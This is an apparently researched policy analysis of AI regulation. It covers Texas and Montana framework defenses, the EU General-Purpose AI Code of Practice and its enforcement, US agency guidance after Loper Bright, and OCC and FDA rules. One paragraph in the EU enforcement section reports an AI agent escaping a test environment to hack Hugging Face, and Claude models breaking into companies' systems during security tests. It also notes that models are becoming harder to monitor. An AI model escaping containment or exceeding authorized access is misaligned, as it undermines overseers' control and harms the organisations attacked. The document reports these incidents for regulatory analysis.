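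The Texas Act also does not specify which date determines the "most recent version". In the invented case, the violation began in March, the company discovered it in June, and the trial might be a year later. Suppose NIST published a new version in August. The fairest choice is probably the version that was current when the company carried out its review, since the company could not have followed one that did not yet exist. The company could also argue that the old version was still "another" recognized framework.

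A revision to the NIST framework could have odd effects even on a careful company. If NIST revised the main framework but not the profile, the most recent profile would still be based on the outdated framework. If NIST dropped a subcategory on bias, a company that had stopped testing for bias might comply with the new version, even though its records would have had an obvious gap under the old one.

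Texas avoided this problem in a law for its own agencies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* requires a state department to write an AI code of ethics for state agencies and local governments, with guidance that aligns with "AI RMF 1.0". That version is easy to identify, but the legislature will have to amend the law if it wants the code to follow a later one. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law follows revisions but gives a business a year to conform to a new version. A similar grace period would solve much of the problem in Texas.

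### Montana and the proposed bills

According to Fryc, Montana's SB 212 imposes a narrow duty on deployers that use AI in critical infrastructure: they must have a risk management framework that considers outside standards. A company could presumably reject parts of the NIST framework and still comply if it could show that it had considered the framework. By contrast, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they use outside standards.

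Fryc also lists 2026 bills from eight states, with three main approaches:

- **Liability.** Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect companies from product liability lawsuits. A developer would have to test its system in line with industry best practices and file a data sheet with the attorney general, covering its training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. A deployer would only need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.
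- **Automated decisions.** Washington's HB 2157 would reward companies with the presumption described earlier, while New York's S 1169 would require a program that conforms to the NIST framework or to another standard that the attorney general designates.
- **Advanced models.** Bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska refer to "industry-consensus best practices" and to national or international standards without naming any. This avoids the problem of versions, but a court would first have to decide what the best practices are.

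The liability bills would matter most to injured people, because protection from product liability could defeat a claim for compensation. Colorado's 2024 defense applied only against the attorney general, and the Texas defense has the same limit. A vague test such as "consistent with industry best practices" would therefore matter more in the liability bills than it does in Texas.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have extended a similar protection to AI certified by a private body. It would have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage, according to Plural Policy's summary. The governor approved the bill on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes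 the signed law as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Companies should check the signed text before relying on summaries of the earlier version.

### Has anyone used these defenses?

No company used the defense in Colorado's 2024 Act, because the state never enforced the Act. In Texas, a low number of court cases would be hard to interpret, because a company that cures its violation within the 60 days never reaches court. The attorney general could be pursuing many violations even if no company used the defense.

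The cybersecurity laws of Ohio, Utah and other states should be a better guide, since they have offered a similar defense for longer and private plaintiffs bring many lawsuits over data breaches. It is unclear how often companies have invoked those defenses or won with them. Published court decisions would give only a partial count, because many breach lawsuits settle, and a strong defense may lower the settlement or discourage a lawsuit without any judge mentioning it. A useful study would search defendants' filings as well as decisions, and record whether each company proved that it had followed the framework.

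Colorado will have better enforcement figures from January 2028, when its attorney general must start reporting each year how many actions the office has filed and completed under the new law, how many chances to cure it has offered, and how many companies failed to use them. But the new law has no framework defense, so these figures will not show how much following NIST's framework protects a company.

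## How does the EU code of practice work, and what has it changed?

A developer can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it obeyed the law, whereas in Texas a company's use of the NIST framework matters only after the company has broken the law. The code is voluntary, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that fail to meet the binding legal duties it covers.

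### From the statute to the code

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the current text, gives providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and show it to regulators on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need about what it can and cannot do
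- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of free, open-source models can skip both kinds of documentation, but not the copyright policy or the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's label for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Article 55 also requires providers of such models to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack.

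Most of these duties are principles, so the Act provides for a code to fill in the detail. Under *Article 56*, the Commission's AI Office helps providers and outside experts draft codes, and the Commission then decides whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. If nobody had produced an adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules, so providers that disliked the drafts had a reason to keep negotiating.

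Once a code passes this assessment, providers may rely on it to show that they comply. Its legal effect is weaker than that of a harmonized standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Unlike the code, a harmonized standard gives providers that meet it a presumption of conformity on the points it covers. According to the code's statement of objectives, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute reproduces, following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

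If a company followed a harmonized standard on documentation and the Commission doubted that it had documented its model's training properly, the Commission would have to show what was wrong. A company that followed the code instead would offer its completed paperwork as evidence, which the Commission could still find insufficient.

The code is also temporary, because Article 53 lets providers rely on it only until a harmonized standard is published. That may take some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, attributes part of the burden on providers of high-risk AI systems to late standards. It postponed the main duties for those systems, which are a separate category.

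### The three chapters

Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Transparency chapter is the easiest to act on. It contains a Model Documentation Form with fields for the information the Act requires, so an engineer can tell when the form is complete. A signatory also agrees to keep old versions of the form for ten years, which would help a court or regulator establish what the company knew about an earlier model.

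The Copyright chapter covers a company's copyright policy and the behavior of its web crawlers. Signatories agree not to bypass paywalls, to obey machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site, and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints. Some of this is easy to check, since a website's owner can search the server logs for crawlers that ignored the instructions. Signatories also agree to take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, but there is much more room to argue about which steps are proportionate.

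The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Its ten commitments cover the process from identifying risks to reporting accidents.

### From a commitment to a filed document

In Commitment 4 of the Safety and Security chapter, a company promises to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before it goes ahead with the model. The company first defines "systemic risk tiers", or levels of dangerous capability, in its Safety and Security Framework, a general policy that it sends to the AI Office. It then tests each new model against the tiers and files a Model Report explaining the result.

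| Step | Fixed by the chapter | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add |
| Define the tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached | The tests, and the score that marks each tier |
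| Judge the result | Allow a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The size of the margin, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Send the Framework | Within five business days of confirming it | How to justify the tiers |
| File the Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith | The argument for release |

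Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier for cyberattacks if it completes 50 percent of a set of simulated break-ins. Its model completes 38 percent. With a 10-point safety margin, the company treats the result as 48 percent and can release the model. A company with a 15-point margin would treat the same result as 53 percent and would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. Either company could defend its choice under Commitment 4. A third company could stay below the threshold by choosing harder simulations, on which the same model would score lower.

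This is close to the NIST framework, under which an organization also sets its own limit, but nobody at NIST receives or reviews that limit. Under the code, the AI Office receives the company's reasoning. An official who thinks the simulations were too hard can say so, request the underlying results and ultimately have the model tested.

The chapter is much more specific about accidents. Under Commitment 9, a company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. An official can check whether a company met these deadlines by comparing dates, although there may be a dispute about when the company learned of its model's role.

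### Who signed

The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 companies that had signed the code and one, xAI, that had signed only part of it.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, AI Studio Delta |
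| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Most leading Western developers have signed the code, but large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code's drafters, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, say it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Both positions are understandable, because the Act already required Meta to assess systemic risks but did not mention the code's risk tiers or five-day deadline.

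Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), but the list has since become shorter. The reason is unclear. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and some of the small firms on the first list may not have provided a general-purpose model at all. The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's reach, because losing five small firms would matter much less than losing Google.

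### What a signature buys

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to deal with the regulator. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, so they know in advance what officials will look for. The Commission also said that, at the start, the AI Office would treat a company as acting in good faith if it signed but needed time to carry out every commitment, such as the cybersecurity measures. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 of the Act requires it to take into account the commitments the company made in a code.

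A company that has not signed the code must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta has not signed any of the code, and xAI has not signed the parts on transparency and copyright.

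The gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that rejected it. Meta can use a different way to judge the risk of cyberattacks, but its lawyers will probably still go through Commitment 4 and explain each departure. Writing that explanation takes work, and an official may disagree with it, so some companies will find it easier to follow the code than to defend an alternative, even if they haven't signed it.

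Signing also has a drawback, because it gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check. A company that refuses can instead argue about what the Act's broader wording requires. Whether signing helps a company overall depends on how closely the AI Office looks at signatories and non-signatories, so its value was hard to judge before enforcement began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. According to Wilson Sonsini, it now has five main powers: it can request documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to correct a problem, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market in serious cases, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so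 a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

The AI Office prefers to talk to the company first, in "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these fail. Rules on how it evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Companies that build on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office if they believe the model's provider has broken the rules, using the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

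The staff is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave that figure for the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted slightly different numbers from a Commission official: 145 people in the whole AI Office, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that favors stronger enforcement, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

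The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. That date fits a news report from two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had been sent requests. The Commission's list of signatories had only 22 names, including xAI, so at least nine of the recipients had probably not signed any part of the code.

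The requests, headed "Simple request for information", have legal force. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether the Act covers their models, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the code became part of the first enforcement step, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

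Officials were also dealing with real accidents. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a US company whose website hosts AI models and data. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told reporters that both developers had informed them before going public (Foo, 2026). But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The dates of the companies' reports would show which is right, and whether the companies met the five-day deadline, if it applied to these incidents.

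In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers published an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, withdrawals from the market and fines. The letter suggests its signers had not yet seen the Commission use those stronger powers.

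They also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. This dependence is a serious weakness in the Commitment 4 process. An official who reads that a model completed 38 percent of the simulated break-ins can question the choice of test, but cannot confirm the figure without access to the model and people who can repeat the test.

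The EU code has got further than the NIST framework on the same measures. Regulators cite it, the largest developers have promised to follow it, and officials have begun to ask whether they do. But answering a request for information mostly takes time and legal fees. It is also difficult to tell how much the code has changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published their own safety frameworks before the drafting began, so any framework they submit to the AI Office may describe work they would have done anyway. Model Reports may show tests or delays that Commitment 4 caused, but companies do not have to publish the reports in full.

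### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission published another code on June 10, 2026, for the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated, for example with a hidden watermark. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Commission and the AI Board found this code adequate on July 8 and 9, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

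About 190 organizations, about half of them small or young firms, had signed the transparency code by the end of July, according to *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code but signed the transparency code's section for providers, so it does not reject all EU codes.

The marking code has more than eight times as many signatures as the general-purpose code, but many more organizations could sign it. The general-purpose code is for the few companies that provide models. The marking code is also open to deployers and to suppliers of watermarking tools, and its signatories include Lufthansa, Lenovo and the jeweler Bulgari. Nobody has counted the organizations eligible for either code, so we can't compare the share that signed. An airline that agrees to label its deepfakes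 also takes on much less work than a developer that agrees to file a Model Report.

The benefits of signing are similar. In *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the European Commission again warns companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information and perhaps a gap analysis. However, national authorities will do much of the checking, and many were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to 高. The duty to mark output has also only just begun to apply to older systems, which had until December 2, 2026, to comply.

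### What developers write on Hugging Face

Both codes involve a few hundred organizations at most, while millions of people share AI models and data online. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) examined how often these people mention the AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest site for such sharing. The study did not search for mentions of the code of practice, so its results concern the AI Act, the law behind the code.

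They collected the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on the site up to September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible. For each, they gathered the "card" (a page describing the item), users' discussions and the short notes developers write when they change a file. This gave them about 4.2 million cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million notes, which they searched for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA".

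The search found 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 notes. Two researchers read all of them and independently sorted each into one of six categories, such as statements about compliance, tools for checking compliance, and false matches. They agreed on 96 percent. Their score on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. They settled their disagreements by discussion. They discarded more than half of the matches, mostly because "AIA" appeared in garbled text or as the code for the Arosi language.

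| | Models | Datasets | Apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 2,012,244 | 731,062 | 1,454,679 | 4,197,985 |
| Cards that refer to the Act | 1,012 | 211 | 171 | 1,394 |
| Share | 0.050% | 0.029% | 0.012% | 0.033% |
| Statements about compliance or responsibility | 955 | 116 | 57 | 1,128 |

Only about one card in 3,000 referred to the Act. Of those that did, 81 percent made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others told users in the EU that they were responsible for compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus more on who is responsible than on how to comply. This is their judgment from reading the cards. They did not separately count the statements that explained a method, so the 81 percent includes statements with and without one.

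Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One card's developer relied on a computing threshold from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, mistakenly attributing it to the Act.

The 0.033 percent figure does not measure compliance. A developer can publish a copyright policy and a training summary on the AI Office's template without naming the Act, and the search would miss both. It also missed private and restricted items and cards in languages other than English. Many of the 4.2 million cards describe small experiments, datasets or apps that have no duties under Article 53 and so have little reason to mention the Act. However, the researchers did not check for repeated text across an owner's items, so some of the 1,128 statements may be copies of one template.

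A study of what the cards contain would come closer to measuring adoption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite one by Kapitsaki, who found that only 3.47 percent of 11,682 popular dataset cards described their source data. That is still about a hundred times the share of cards that name the Act.

The discussions were less informative. Only 41 were relevant, and users alleged a violation in 15 of those. One user had started ten of the 15, and other users reported that person for spam in three of them. But one discussion did show a change in practice: the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said it had retired them partly to simplify its range of models and partly to prepare for the AI Act's requirements in 2026.

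## What force does agency guidance have, and how long does it last?

A US agency can publish guidance much faster than a regulation. To issue a regulation, which has the force of law, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to them in a final rule. This can take years. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts policy statements and interpretations of existing law from this process, so an agency can publish guidance as soon as its officials agree on the text. It can usually withdraw guidance just as quickly, whereas repealing a regulation generally means going through the whole process again.

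An agency that uses this faster route cannot create new duties. Bank regulators have written this limit into their own rules. Under its *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, the OCC does not take enforcement action on the basis of guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a matching rule, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, to codify a statement that five agencies issued in 2018.

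Under its rule, the OCC also intends to limit numerical thresholds in its guidance and to present any it includes as examples. Guidance for banks is therefore vague partly on purpose, because a line such as "validate every model every 12 months" would look like a regulation issued without the rulemaking process.

### Courts after Loper Bright

Agencies sometimes use guidance to explain what they think a statute means. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that for four decades, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to two in *Loper Bright* on June 28, 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

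Courts can still consider an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). The weight of that view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how valid its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. *Loper Bright* changed less for guidance than for regulations, because the Supreme Court had already decided in 2001 that informal texts would usually get only *Skidmore* weight.

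Suppose a lender uses a complex model to reject a loan application and tells the applicant only that her score was too low. In a 2022 circular on such cases, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to find. If the applicant sued, a judge could adopt the circular's argument if it was convincing but would not have to accept it just because the CFPB wrote it.

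Agencies still often win in court. A study cited in Bloomberg Law's *California Was Decades Ahead of Loper Bright on Agency Deference* found that federal appeals courts applying *Skidmore* accepted the agency's reading 60 percent of the time. That figure overstates *Skidmore*'s effect, since the judges would have read some of those statutes the same way without any guidance. Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters, said agencies' win rates had stayed fairly consistent since *Loper Bright*. But agencies may have changed which positions they defend, so a steady win rate doesn't show that courts give their views as much weight as before.

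Appeals courts disagree about how much weight agency interpretations still carry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025). The law firm Benesch reports that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided that it cannot defer to an agency but can give "due respect" to a thorough and well-reasoned interpretation. McGinnis and Pillari (2026) object to any version of *Skidmore* that gives the government extra credit for expertise, because a private litigant would never get the same credit. The argument for some extra weight is that an agency may have applied a statute to thousands of companies before a judge first sees it.

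This debate matters much more for texts like the CFPB's circular than for the OCC's November 2026 framework on AI, which mostly describes what a bank might do and seldom interprets a statute. The framework has influence because the OCC's examiners use it.

### What the OCC's examiners may look for

The OCC framework has sixteen components, which it groups into six "pillars". A few components appear under more than one pillar.

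| Pillar | Subjects | Something an examiner may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Permitted use | Whether the bank recorded what an AI agent may and may not do |
| Risk | Risk classification | Whether the bank could reverse the agent's decisions |
| Control | Human control, model risk, data, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Whether a person approves each action or only monitors the agent |
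| Oversight | Governance, human control, monitoring, reporting | Which executive is accountable for the agent |
| Resilience | Operations, cybersecurity | Whether the bank has tested a way to suspend the agent |
| Assurance | Testing, records, vendors, audit | How rigorous and independent the tests are |

Nearly all the verbs in the OCC's framework are "may" or "could". For example, a bank "may" document before deployment which systems an agent can access and when a person should review its work, according to Morrison Foerster. The OCC says that banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much AI risk they will accept, but that the board and senior managers "may" establish one. The OCC calls its method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers "illustrative", so a bank can keep its own tiers.

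Suppose a bank lets an agent approve customer refunds of up to $500, and the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day. Under what the OCC calls human-in-the-loop control, a person would approve every refund before the bank paid it. At two minutes each, that would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time employees could do. Under human-on-the-loop control, one or two people would monitor the agent and step in when something looked wrong. If the agent wrongly approved 1 percent of refunds and nobody noticed for three days, the bank could lose up to $30,000.

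The framework lists factors for choosing between these controls, including the consequences of a mistake, the volume of work and whether the bank can undo the action, but it does not specify how large a loss would justify eight more employees. An examiner could accept either arrangement at a large bank and worry about the cheaper one at a small bank.

### Why a bank would follow it anyway

Banks have a legal duty to operate safely and soundly. When an examiner finds a practice that threatens this, the OCC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that it expects the bank to address. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the OCC can take enforcement action.

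The OCC's rule prohibits examiners from criticizing a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, but lets them cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. An examiner could not write that the refund bank had failed to follow the framework's resilience component, but she could write that the bank has no quick way to stop an agent that is losing money. The bank would have to deal with the same problem either way, so its managers have good reason to read the examiners' questions in advance.

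The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in May 2025 that the OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention related to AI since fiscal year 2020. The figure does not show how many referred to guidance, and it excludes milder pressure. In a review of AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023, for example, the OCC issued no matters requiring attention but made several observations and recommendations. It found that some banks rated their AI models as low risk, which may mean weaker controls and less frequent checks, and that all seven provided limited information on their efforts to check for bias.

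Future counts will be hard to compare with the 17. The OCC has revised its policy to focus on problems that materially affect a bank's safety or compliance with the law, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The number could therefore fall even if banks don't manage AI any better.

### What the 2011 guidance did to banks

The best evidence that banks follow non-binding texts comes from the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued on model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance recommended that people independent of a model's developers validate it, which means checking that it works as intended and finding its limits.

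Before 2011, banks typically had a handful of validators, and traders often controlled the models they used, according to *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling*, which attributes much of the change since then to SR 11-7. By 2024, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more, according to a survey of 100 senior risk leaders by RMA (2024), a bankers' association. More than 90 percent of respondents formally reviewed their riskiest models every year. In a separate survey reported by GARP, an association of risk managers, regulatory compliance was the most common reason for having a validation team.

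The guidance was one of several causes. The 2008 financial crisis had also given banks reasons to distrust models, and they now have many more models to check. No similar group of banks went without the guidance, so its share of the 115 validators can't be measured. The timing does suggest that supervision mattered. Smaller banks felt pressure from regulators several years after the largest ones and were still building up their validation work in 2023, according to Thomas Gregory, the survey's designer, in The RMA Journal's *Highlights and Analysis from RMA's Second Model Risk Management Survey* (2023).

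Some banks did more than the 2011 guidance recommended. It described validating models "at some fixed interval" as good practice, and many readers took this to be an annual requirement, which the regulators never wrote. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges that even small banks with simple models ran full annual validations or hired their own modeling teams. The OCC promised to remind its examiners that annual validation was not required, which suggests that some of them had also misread the guidance.

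On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk, so a bank that stopped validating important models could still face action. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, called the changes "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), which suggests that bankers can find guidance actionable because it leaves them more choice.

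The new guidance covers other AI models but not generative AI or AI agents. Many banks were already treating AI separately. Before the change, 59 percent of respondents to a survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, said their institutions kept a separate inventory of AI systems, up from 14 percent a year earlier. Systems in the separate inventory often received weaker checks, and 42 percent of respondents said they never validated them. Human review was the most common control, at 71 percent, while only 6 percent tested for bias or fairness. The OCC's November framework covers generative AI and AI agents.

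### The FDA as gatekeeper

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make companies pay attention to its guidance more directly, because a company generally cannot sell a medical device that poses more than a low risk until the agency has reviewed it. The FDA prints "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its guidance, and an applicant may use another approach that satisfies the law. But FDA staff need a good reason and a supervisor's agreement to depart from guidance, so a company that follows it has a fairly good idea of what the reviewer will accept. A company that takes another approach may have to answer more questions, and the review clock stops while it answers them.

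Developers often want to retrain an AI model after it goes on sale, but a significant change normally requires another FDA review. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 explains what to include in a plan for AI.

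For example, a company whose software detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might propose in its plan to retrain the software on images from more hospitals. It would release an update only if the software finds at least 92 percent of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of 500 positive images, with no increase in false alarms. The company can release an update that finds 470 of them (94 percent) and meets the false-alarm condition, but not one that finds 455 (91 percent). If the company wants to use the software on children and the plan covers only adults, it has to apply again.

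The company chose the 92 percent figure, much as a company following the NIST framework sets its own limit. However, an FDA reviewer has examined this figure, and the company would break the law if it released a significant update that missed it and had no new application. The guidance is not binding, but it has helped create a legal requirement for this one product.

The number of devices with these plans is a better measure of adoption than a survey, because each plan is part of a legal authorization and the FDA recommends mentioning it in the device's public summary. The count should be compared with the number of AI devices authorized since the plans became available, because the FDA's whole list includes hundreds of older devices. Even then, it would show only how many companies obtained permission to update their software this way, not how many have released an update under a plan or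 whether the updates made the software safer.

### What agencies withdrew in 2025 and 2026

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, days after the change of president. One of the documents explained how the four-fifths ratio applied to hiring software. That May, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its circulars on AI and credit denials. In April 2026, the bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 and rescinded several related texts, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists.

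| Guidance | Issued | Withdrawn or removed | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC on credit scoring models | 1997 | April 2026 | 29 years |
| SR 11-7 on model risk | April 2011 | April 2026 | 15 years |
| Bank regulators on models that detect money laundering | April 2021 | April 2026 | 5 years |
| CFPB on credit denials by complex algorithms | May 2022 | May 2025 | 3 years |
| EEOC on AI and discrimination in hiring | May 2023 | January 2025 | 20 months |
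| CFPB on the reasons lenders give for AI denials | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months |

The table shows how vulnerable recent documents are to a change of government, but not how long guidance lasts on average, because it includes only texts that agencies dropped. SR 11-7 lasted through three changes of president, long enough for banks to build departments around it, while the EEOC's document on hiring had less than two years to influence practice.

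The laws that the guidance interpreted stayed in force after it was withdrawn. Lenders still have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and job applicants can still sue over discrimination by software. A court can still consider the reasoning in a withdrawn circular, though an agency that has changed its position does badly on the consistency factor of the *Skidmore* test. Companies mostly lost an explanation of how an old law applies to a new technology, and they became somewhat less afraid that the agency would enforce it.

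It is unclear whether the withdrawals changed what companies do. In hiring, any effect of the missing guidance would be hard to separate from that of an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination. Credit would be easier to study, because a researcher could compare rejection letters from before and after May 2025 to see whether lenders' reasons became vaguer.

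The ProSight survey provides a baseline for later comparison. More than 75 percent of the institutions surveyed reviewed their riskiest models every year, and about 30 percent did not validate their least risky ones. If later surveys show fewer reviews of the riskiest models, the change in guidance would be a plausible cause. Fewer checks on the least risky models would be weaker evidence of harm, because the regulators wanted banks to spend less time on them.

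### Renaming AI

A president can also change the terms agencies use in guidance. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their reports, websites, policy documents and other nonstatutory texts. As Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, the order does not change the legal definition of AI or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation on a federal definition and on existing references to AI in statutes.

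The OCC framework cites the statutory definition and then adds a reference to the technologies' "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities." That addition doesn't help determine whether a particular program is AI, so a bank's lawyers would be wise to rely on the statute.

State laws that name federal texts should still work after the change of name. The Texas defense, for example, refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile. If NIST called the next version the "Generative SI Profile", a court would very probably treat it as the same document under a new title. A new definition from Congress would cause more problems, because a federal text might then cover different systems from the state law that cites it.

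The new name also makes influence harder to measure. A search of federal documents for "artificial intelligence" would show a sharp drop after September 2026, even if agencies were writing about the subject as much as before.

### The UK's statutory codes

British law gives some guidance more weight in court. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, must write codes of practice on certain subjects, including data sharing and online services that children are likely to use. A minister puts each code before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to reject it.

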